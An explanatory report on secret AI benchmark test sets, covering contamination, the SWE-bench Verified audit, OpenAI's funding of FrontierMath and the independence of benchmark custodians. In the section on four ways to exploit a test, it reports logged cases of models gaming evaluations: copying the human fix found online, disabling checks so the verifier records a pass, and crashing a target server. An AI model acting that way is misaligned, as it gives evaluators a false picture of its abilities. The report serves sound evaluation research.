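# Private test sets for frontier AI and the third parties that hold them

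## Why test questions are kept secret

A private test set is a benchmark whose makers keep the questions secret so that AI companies cannot train their models on them or tune their systems to them. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks, such as 5,000 competition mathematics problems or 500 bugs in real computer programs, with a fixed rule for marking the answers. The model attempts every item inside a harness, which is the software around a model during a test (its prompts, memory, tools and limits). A verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, often does the marking. The result is a single figure, usually the percentage of items the model got right.

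### From the score to new questions

People who read that figure rarely care about the 500 bugs themselves, which human programmers fixed long ago. The score is useful because it indicates how the model would do on similar questions it has not yet been given.

In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The test can only estimate generalized accuracy. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that estimate is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), so a score of 80% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test while the difference between them on new questions remains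 uncertain.

The formula assumes that the model performs on the test questions as it would on new ones. Contamination, meaning that test questions or answers reach a model's training data, breaks that assumption, and widening the margin does not fix the problem. Contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers (the companies or groups that train the models) collect enormous quantities of text and code from the web, which can easily include a published benchmark. Overfitting is the broader problem, in which a score rises on one test without the same rise on new questions measuring the same ability. Contamination is one cause, but a team can also overfit to a test by keeping whichever version of its model scores best on it, even if none of the questions enter the training data.

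Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, contaminated models on purpose to measure the effect. They trained small language models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test half of MATH, a set of competition problems, into the training text. Models that had seen up to about ten copies scored close to those that had seen none, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near-perfect. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, the scores fell back to practically zero. The models had memorized the solutions and learned no mathematics. The figure of 100 copies does not carry over to commercial models, because these models were tiny by current standards (at most 344 million parameters) and further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The experiment does show that a model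 can score near-perfectly on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known test to be compromised recently is SWE-bench Verified, which for a year and a half was the standard test of whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report or request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the original report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model can't see. Some of these tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken.

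OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers screen each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. It stopped using the set in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

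OpenAI's audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a detail of the solution that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one problem from the pylint project asks for a program to take account of type hints, but the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. The other seven had various other faults.

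The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems. The 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16.4% of the whole set is faulty, even if the other 362 problems have no faults. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated 5–10%, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a much smaller check that found few unfair tests. Project maintainers reviewed 31 rejected repairs to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid repair. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI checked problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be concentrated, while METR's reviewers asked whether they would accept the repair into their project, which is a stricter standard than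 whether it works.

OpenAI's other argument concerned contamination. It had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem over 15 turns, varying its approach, while another model judged how much unprompted detail they gave. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames in the web framework Django, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples like this but not the number of problems for which each model did it.

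Contamination also helps models pass faulty tests. One Django problem has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report does not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after noting in its reasoning that such a parameter had appeared around version 4.1. A model that did not know this would have had to guess. Scores kept rising after the audit. Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that the top result was 93.9%. At that score, about 30 problems remain unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 50 or so of the 82 that the auditors considered extremely difficult or impossible. Exposure to the answers is the likelier explanation for a good part of this, though the auditors may have been too severe or the model may have guessed well.

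OpenAI was not a disinterested judge of this benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, but outside evidence supports what it said about contamination. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on disguised code, with files and functions renamed, definitions reordered and passages near the bug rewritten. The program's behaviour and the bug itself stayed the same. Three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points on the full benchmark, and a fourth lost 14.4 points on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This is weak evidence, because the model solved only 19 of those problems, and a loss in proportion to the one on the older problems would have been only four or five.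 Renaming alone also caused most of the drop on the older problems, and it removes some legitimate knowledge of Django that would be useful in a coding assistant. Chen and colleagues also tested recall directly. They found signs of leakage in over 65% of problems for every model, though they counted naming the right file as a sign. For more than 18% of the problems, the models produced parts of the actual repair or its tests.

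The obvious remedy is to stop publishing the questions. *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. OpenAI also ended its account by calling for privately written tests.

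### The parties, and three levels of exposure

Secret test questions need a custodian, a body that holds them and decides who sees them and whose models take the test. The custodian wants people to believe its scores, but it also needs money and access to the models, both of which may have to come from the companies it is testing.

The question writers want pay or credit, and often want to know how well models do on a task of their own. NIST is setting itself up as a custodian through a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It offers organisations that hand over data a careful measurement of leading models on their own task, without the work of running the test. A funder wants the test to exist and may want to influence what it covers or see it early. A funder can also be an AI developer, as OpenAI was when it funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and that funding led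 to a dispute.

Developers want a high score to publish, but they also want an accurate one for their own use. OpenAI, for example, uses such results in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Developers also want to keep other people from obtaining the model itself. Most readers of the score have no part in the testing arrangement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among them. These readers want to know how the model will do on their own work, which no test covers, and they usually cannot check how the score was produced.

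Test questions fall into three levels of exposure, depending on who can get at them:

- Public questions are open to anyone, developers included.
- A semi-private set consists of unpublished questions that the custodian nonetheless sends to developers' servers when it tests their models.
- A fully private set consists of unpublished questions that run only where the custodian controls the computers. No developer ever receives them.

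The middle level exists because most leading models run only on their developers' machines, so anyone testing one has to send it the questions. The usual protection after that is zero data retention, a contractual promise that the provider stores neither the prompts nor the model's outputs. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, acknowledges in its *Official Testing Policy* that limited leakage remains possible, and calls the set semi-private for that reason.

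The broader term "held-out set" covers test questions or solutions that the custodian keeps from the model's developers. A benchmark can publish its questions and hold out only the answers. SWE-bench Verified held out neither. Its harness hid the tests from the model during the run, but the tests and the fixes were on a public website, where any developer could scrape them.

### Four ways to exploit a test

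A developer, or the model itself, can gain an undeserved score in four ways, by design or by accident.

1. Obtain the questions or answers, before the test or during it. A model that has to repair an old version of a program looks up the newer version online and copies the repair.
2. Learn from repeated scores. A developer hands in the same answers twice with a single one changed, and a rise in the score reveals that the new answer is right.
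3. Train on look-alikes, that is, on many generated questions of the same kind as the secret ones. A model invents puzzles in the style of the published samples and solves them, a verifier discards the wrong solutions, and the model trains on the rest, over and over, a loop that the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as able to reach millions of tasks.
4. Profit from faulty questions or scoring. A model switches off the check that its code would have failed, and the verifier records a pass.

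The copied repair and the disabled check both come from real test records. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. They found that on SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by looking up code and at least 0.2% by disabling checks. On an internal security test, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the target server, when the task was to break into it through a particular flaw. These figures cover only what a model does while the test is running, and not exposure in training, which leaves no such trace in a log.

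Secrecy directly addresses only the leaking of questions and answers, and even preventing leaks also requires safeguards in the harness. For example, Epoch AI cuts off network access during SWE-bench Verified and deletes the later history of each project, which contains the human solution. Even when a custodian keeps the questions secret, it still gives out scores, and developers still know what kind of question to expect.

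Keeping test questions secret does not fix faulty grading. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken. Some of its tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. METR had project maintainers judge 296 AI-written repairs to problems in SWE-bench Verified. It estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their judgments.

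## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the questions

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

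According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The answer is a definite mathematical object, often a whole number, which a verifier can compare with the correct one. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a contributor's account of the project, states that the answer must be a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so. No model will guess such a number. But even a very small leak can be damaging, since a model that had memorized one line of digits per problem would get a perfect score without doing any mathematics.

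### From the first paper to Epoch AI's clarification

Epoch AI released the first version of its FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024. The best models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems. The paper did not mention a funder. Epoch AI later wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the release but received permission only when OpenAI was about to announce its next model.

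OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reproduces this comparison from OpenAI's marketing material. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran the test itself, without Epoch AI's involvement, on a 180-problem version dated 26 November. Also on 20 December, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper with a new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." This showed that OpenAI had helped, but not that it owned the problems or had the solutions.

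In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained about the arrangement on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and was using them to check its models.

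Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied on the site that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

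Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, responded separately on Reddit, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reprinted his comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had the dataset and had tested o3 in-house. He personally believed the score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the problems. But Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen, and Glazer promised that this test would be "airtight".

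*Fortune* covered the dispute on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The article quoted Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI progress, who thought OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to general human-level intelligence than it was. Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the problems directly, indirectly or through variations generated from them. Meyer had also asked OpenAI about training but had not yet received an answer.

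By 24 January, Epoch AI had published its clarification, which set out the ownership terms for the first time, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI had denied that the company used the problems in developing o3.

### Ownership, access and the verbal promise

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI and owns them, according to the clarification. It has the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it was to receive only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it may not share questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent.

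Epoch AI decides who takes the test, but OpenAI largely controls who sees the questions. Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to share them with anyone else, whether to give Google the same set of problems or to let a university group check them for errors.

The promise not to train on the problems is much less well documented than the ownership. It was verbal, and the public knows of it from Besiroglu's reply. The clarification covers ownership, access and sharing, but not training. The two sides may later remember the terms of a verbal promise differently, and nobody else can read them. As Besiroglu described it, the promise also covered only training, and not the use of scores to choose between versions of a model. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post from that January, called for a written agreement stating whether a company may use such problems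 for training, for checking models during development or only for a final evaluation.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from March 2026, gives a precise count of the private problems that OpenAI has. The count excludes 12 samples that Epoch AI has published.

| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Held out by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
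| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 questions with their solutions |
| Total | 338 | 318 | 265 | |

OpenAI therefore had 94% of the private questions and 78% of the solutions. The 53 problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld are roughly the 50 mentioned in the clarification. The arrangement for Tier 4, which Epoch AI added later, is stricter, because Epoch AI withheld both the question and the solution for 20 of the problems.

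These numbers describe the first version of the benchmark. Epoch AI released a corrected version with 12 fewer problems in June 2026. On its page for that version, Epoch AI says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" and gives no new count.

OpenAI has both the questions and the answers for 265 FrontierMath problems that are secret from the public and from every other developer. This arrangement does not fit any of the usual levels of exposure, and a reader would not guess it from hearing FrontierMath called "private".

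### Why withholding a solution protects less than withholding the question

Two days after the clarification appeared, the economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a developer that has a question can work out the solution. He argued that a problem is no use in a test unless somebody can solve it, and that if Epoch AI can find mathematicians to do so, OpenAI can pay other mathematicians, or even the same ones.

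Solutions to all 53 problems would cost little. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* puts the fee for writing a problem at around $300 to $1,000. At the upper figure, the total would be $53,000. Solving someone else's problem can take much longer than writing one's own, but even at ten times that rate the total would be only about half a million dollars.

OpenAI might not need the mathematicians, because it could run its strongest model on a question a few hundred times and see whether one long number kept coming up. Unrelated mistakes rarely lead to the same 20 digits, so agreement between the runs would suggest that the number is right. This method can fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem suspects something similar, that models adopt a plausible assumption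 and never try to prove it. But in general, withholding the solutions from a company matters less as its models improve.

A developer can use even an unsolved question to see which area of mathematics to prepare its model for. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. A developer that had the question could look for such papers in advance and include them in its model's training data. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so here.

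Withholding solutions protects against accidents. If a file of questions without answers slips into the training data, the model has no answers to memorize. Withholding solutions also keeps the developer from grading its model's attempts against the official key, which makes the problems much less convenient as an in-house test. But the critics were concerned about a determined company, which could get around both obstacles.

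If Epoch AI also withholds the question, a developer can prepare only for the general type of problem until the first test. After that, the protection depends on how the developer handles the questions it has received. Epoch AI had technical problems with its usual method when testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, so it ran the test manually on the ChatGPT website, and the 20 withheld questions passed through OpenAI's servers. Those questions are therefore semi-private in relation to OpenAI, and no part of FrontierMath is fully private.

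### Conflicting statements from Epoch AI

Besiroglu and Glazer gave different accounts of the held-out set. In his reply, Besiroglu described a set that Epoch AI already had and that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it, by choosing problems at random from a larger batch that would be added to the benchmark. The clarification supports Glazer's account, since Epoch AI was then "finalizing" the 50 problems. The benchmark was also unfinished. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that the roughly 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were completed in March 2025.

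Besiroglu had described the held-out set as unseen by OpenAI, and Glazer had promised a test with "zero prior exposure". The clarification contradicts both statements, because under the published terms OpenAI would receive all 50 questions. The statements would be compatible if Epoch AI meant to test o3 before handing over the questions, but it did not say so. Either way, the held-out set was not finished when OpenAI announced its 25.2% score, so nobody could have used it to check the result.

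The accounts also conflict on what the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell its contributors. Besiroglu wrote that it "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from naming the funder or disclosing that OpenAI had access to much of the data. According to the clarification, the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both can be true if the contract forbade Epoch AI to name OpenAI but let it mention an unnamed AI company. This would fit Besiroglu's statement, in the same reply, that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without saying which. It would also shift much of the blame from OpenAI to Epoch AI. In Besiroglu's account, the contributors were uninformed mainly because OpenAI had insisted on secrecy and Epoch AI had agreed to it. If the clarification is right, Epoch AI could have told every contributor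 that an AI company was paying, but it told only some.

If the contract also barred Epoch AI from discussing data access, as Besiroglu wrote, then Epoch AI could not have told contributors, even those who knew about OpenAI's sponsorship, that OpenAI would receive their solutions. Outsiders know the contract only from Epoch AI's descriptions, so they cannot determine which account is more accurate.

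### The objections of contributors and critics

The contributors complained mainly that they had not been able to give informed consent. They had agreed to keep their problems secret, which made sense if the purpose was to keep the problems from AI companies, but OpenAI, the company with the best score, turned out to have them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* adds that some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part had they known. Some were worried about the risks of AI and may have thought they were helping the public keep track of it. But a developer can also use a hard test to build stronger models, and the contributors had no chance to decline to help with that.

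Not all contributors felt misled. One commented under the same post that an industry sponsor had seemed likely from the start, with OpenAI the obvious guess. This mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and in hindsight thought staying was right. One person's account is a poor defence of the secrecy, because contributors should not have to guess who will own their work.

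Later events suggest that Epoch AI could have been open about OpenAI's role from the beginning. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recounts that in May 2025, four months after the dispute, Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write harder problems. OpenAI's role was public by then. The meeting doesn't show how many people declined the invitation, but enough accepted for it to go ahead.

Critics also objected that the arrangement was unfair to other developers. Romer compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early and can pay for help in preparing answers, while the other pupils first see them in the exam room. In 2026, for example, Epoch AI used Tier 4 to test Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that uses AI agents to assist with research. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the system's developers did not see the problems, according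 to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. OpenAI had 28 of the same 48, with solutions. A Tier 4 ranking of the two companies' systems therefore compares OpenAI, which could have prepared for more than half of the problems, whether or not it did, with Google, which could not.

Epoch AI could not remove this inequality without OpenAI's permission to share the problems. Sharing them with every developer would also have ended the secrecy that made the test valuable. The stricter terms for Tier 4 are a better remedy, because they leave OpenAI with almost no advantage on the 20 withheld problems. They also address Romer's point about solutions, though only for 6% of the private problems.

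### The defence of Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI's defence begins with its need for funding. According to the clarification, it approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. At $300 to $1,000 a problem, writers' fees for 300 problems would total $90,000 to $300,000, before project staff salaries and the cost of reviewing the problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI's payment for developing the benchmark but not the amount. Without OpenAI, the test might well have been much smaller or not existed at all.

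This is a good reason to accept OpenAI's money, but a weaker one to accept the other terms, such as keeping the funder secret and handing over the solutions. Besiroglu conceded the point about secrecy, writing that any deal should have required openness with the contributors.

Jason Rute (2025) defended Epoch AI on different grounds in a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He wrote that people were being far too hard on Epoch AI, even though it had made "a huge mistake". He argued that most benchmarks had been public until recently, so any company could train on them, and that FrontierMath was well protected by that standard even with a copy at OpenAI. The comparison holds for the risk of contamination but not for fairness or honesty. Every developer has equal access to a public test and readers know it is public, whereas many people believed that no developer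 had the FrontierMath problems.

OpenAI also had its own reason not to train on the problems. A developer needs hard questions whose answers the model hasn't seen to tell whether a new method works, and training on a few hundred of them would spoil the test for a small gain. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* criticizes the arrangement but considers training unlikely for this reason. One commenter there doubted that the problems gave OpenAI much of an advantage, since it could have hired mathematicians to write its own with only a modest delay.

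Glazer went further and wrote that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about its internal results. Romer thought this naive. A scientist's reputation is a reasonable guarantee of honesty, because a scientist caught lying about a result loses a career. But Romer argued that a technology company competing for control of a market may gain from a lie that lasts only until it has won, because its customers then have nowhere else to go.

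Both arguments have some merit, because a company can want an accurate test for its researchers and a high number for its announcement. The researchers' interest makes it less likely that OpenAI trained on the problems, because training on them would have ruined them for later use. It gives the company little reason to avoid running or presenting the test in the most flattering way, since the problems stay usable afterwards. There were signs that OpenAI did this. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at the level of mathematics olympiads for school pupils, and OpenAI did not say how many of o3's correct answers came from that quarter. Glazer later wrote that Epoch AI did not know what explained OpenAI's higher reported scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. The possibilities included extreme amounts of computing, extra tools and a vote among many attempts. All of these can be legitimate,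 but they make a score hard to compare with one from Epoch AI's standard harness.

### What is known about misuse

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. McAleese's denial, which the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce collected along with the other statements, was more specific than Besiroglu's description of the verbal promise. McAleese said that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on any data aimed at FrontierMath, and had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. According to McAleese, OpenAI downloaded the problems for testing long after freezing the training data and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

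The dates are consistent with the denial. The version of FrontierMath that OpenAI used was 24 days old when OpenAI announced o3, which left little time to train on that file. However, OpenAI could have received some of the problems earlier. The denial also comes from an interested party, and no outsider has examined the relevant records.

Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3, but Epoch AI later ran one. For more recent models, Epoch AI can also compare scores on problems shared with OpenAI and problems withheld from it. In March 2026, it found no statistically significant difference for GPT-5.4 Pro. Neither result can show what OpenAI has done with the problems internally.

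McAleese spoke only about o1 and o3. OpenAI has had the problems while developing every later model, and what it has used them for since then is not public. It is also not known whether the two organisations ever put the verbal promise in writing.

After the dispute, Epoch AI changed its disclosure policy and committed to telling contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publishing this information. Its project page now names OpenAI as a supporter. OpenAI has remained a client and, according to Epoch AI, paid for two more projects in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Open Problems is a separate benchmark of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

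## Who holds the test, and what keeps the holder independent

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns the problems it commissioned and can read most of them. Other custodians divide funding, ownership and access differently. A custodian's independence also depends on who can delay or stop the publication of a result.

A custodian has a conflict of interest when it, or someone with power over it, gains from a particular score. It can favour one developer without falsifying anything, for example by writing the kind of question that the developer's models answer well, declining to test a rival, or holding back a poor result until after the product launch. Such favours are harder to detect when the test is private, because outsiders cannot rerun it.

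Four custodians illustrate the main arrangements. The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on private tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. OpenAI built the science benchmark FrontierScience and keeps part of it private. The table excludes the exposure that comes from sending questions to developers' servers during a test.

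| Custodian | Who pays | Who owns the secret questions | Who can read them | Who can delay or stop a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation | Donors, including AI developers | The foundation | The foundation and a few trusted parties | The foundation, within its own 30-day limit |
| Scale AI | Scale AI, in which Meta has a 49% stake | Scale AI | Scale AI and the experts it hires | Scale AI |
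| CAISI | US taxpayers | CAISI, for the tests it builds | CAISI and the partners it builds tests with | The US administration |
| OpenAI (FrontierScience) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and the scientists who wrote and reviewed them | OpenAI |

### The ARC Prize Foundation's rules

François Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize Foundation without money from AI companies. In November 2025, according to the foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, five AI labs gave money for ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small interactive games. The money was for more and better games, the software to run them and wider use by researchers. The labs were therefore helping to pay for a test that their own models might take.

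The foundation has published a testing policy meant to keep donors from gaining an advantage. Outsiders can check some of its rules, at least partly.

One such rule is that the foundation names all its donors on its website, though outsiders cannot tell whether the list is complete. An earlier version, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, included one anonymous donor and did not disclose how much the investment firm a16z gave. The disclosed amounts totaled about $714,000, the largest being $100,000 from Google. AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation* lists $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea as of August 2026, so each of these two AI companies has given more than the earlier list's disclosed total.

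The publication deadline is easier to check. The foundation publishes results for a public model within 30 days of finishing the test, and for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after its release. Sponsors cannot impose a longer delay. Anyone can compare the dates, but only for tests they know about. If a developer has an unreleased model tested, dislikes the score and never releases the model, the 30 days never begin and the public may never learn of the test.

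The foundation also decides which models to test. It expects a commercial provider to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has a reason not to overfit to a benchmark. Readers can see which models are on the leaderboard but not which ones the foundation turned down.

The ARC Prize Foundation makes the membership of its academic panel public. When it announced the panel, it named four professors to audit the testing process. The panel now has three members, and the foundation says they give the policy a "high-level review" without examining every result. The panel's findings are not public, and the policy does not commit the foundation to publishing them. The foundation's testing software is open source, so a sceptic can at least rerun the public tasks and look for errors in the method.

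The most important rule is that sponsors get no privileged access to the semi-private or private tasks, or to unpublished methods and future designs. If the foundation follows this rule, a donor cannot use its donation to get the questions early. But outsiders have to trust the foundation, because they cannot check who has opened the files, and the policy does not name the "small number of trusted parties" with access to the private set.

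The foundation's fundraising is also hard to reconcile with its policy, which rules out any special influence for sponsors over how it develops its benchmarks. Under "Donor Benefits", its earlier donation page offered selected donors a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for new benchmarks, and mentioned possible board seats for significant contributors. A developer that learned the format of the next test a year early could start training on look-alike questions without seeing any of the secret ones. The foundation may have since dropped the offer.

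The recusal rule also relies on trust. Staff and board members must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any lab whose models the foundation tests, and must stay out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. The policy does not require the foundation to publish these disclosures or say who stepped aside.

Two of the three board members listed on the donation page, Chollet and Knoop, also work at Ndea, the AI company that is now a major donor. The rule would keep them out of decisions about Ndea, but it does not mention decisions about Ndea's competitors, whose scores they also have an interest in. This gap does not mean that either has acted improperly.

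If the foundation concludes that a developer has targeted its secret tasks or otherwise manipulated a result, it can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the developer permanently. The board recommends what to do after hearing from the panel. The foundation promises to be open about the outcome, so the public would hear of any penalty, but not of violations the foundation missed or chose not to pursue. The policy penalizes only those who submit models and sets no penalty for a breach by the foundation itself.

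### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI introduced its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024, with private questions that it said "can't be gamed". Under the main safeguard, described in Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a developer's models are eligible only the first time any of them is prompted with the questions, because the developer could afterwards find the questions in its logs. Scale AI may make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, and it then greys out the model's entry.

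This rule is stricter than the ARC Prize Foundation's practice of testing successive models from the same developer on the same semi-private tasks. It makes it hard for a developer to copy questions from the logs or learn from repeated scores. But the exceptions cover the launches for which a developer most wants a good score, and the rule doesn't address Scale AI's own interests.

Those interests were a problem even before Meta's investment, because Scale AI sold training data to the companies it ranked. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) argued that such a vendor has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients. The paper also described how a vendor could favour clients unintentionally. If the same people write answers for training and later judge models, they may prefer a model that has learned to write like them.

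To simulate this, Bansal and Maini trained two copies of a small model on answers to the same 10,000 instructions, one on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to about 800 new requests. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39.1% when Claude did.

The judges clearly disagreed, in the direction that Bansal and Maini expected. But with only one pair of models, the experiment cannot show which judge was biased, because Claude's student model may have been better. The experiment also used language models in place of Scale AI's human experts. Bias is less of a worry when a program marks the answers, as in many coding tests, although the vendor still chooses the tasks. Maini was also connected to the data business through the company DatologyAI.

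In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for $14.8 billion, according to the Wikipedia article *Scale AI*. The shares carry no votes, and Scale AI remained a separate company, but its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for a senior post at Meta. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Meta’s $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* that much of the investment required Scale AI to do future work for Meta. Meta, which develops its own AI models, therefore became a part-owner and guaranteed customer of a company that ranks them.

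Meta cannot outvote Scale AI's other shareholders, but Scale AI's managers have obvious reasons to keep it happy. Perrigo (2025) reported in *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* that some of Meta's rivals took their business elsewhere. Their departure reduced Scale AI's incentive to favour them and probably made it more dependent on Meta for income.

Scale AI's 2024 rules contain nothing about developers that own part of the company or buy its data. Bansal and Maini had suggested two remedies from finance: a public statement of the evaluator's financial interests, and a barrier between the staff who sell data and those who run the tests. Scale AI said in 2024 that it planned to have outside organisations review its work. A dependable outside review would matter more now than it did then, because Scale AI has continued its private rankings. In April 2026, its *Leaderboards*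 still included a private version of the coding test SWE-Bench Pro.

### The US government's tester

CAISI does not need donations or customers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to succeed. NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek included a statement that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". CAISI therefore has a political reason to find that Chinese models are behind.

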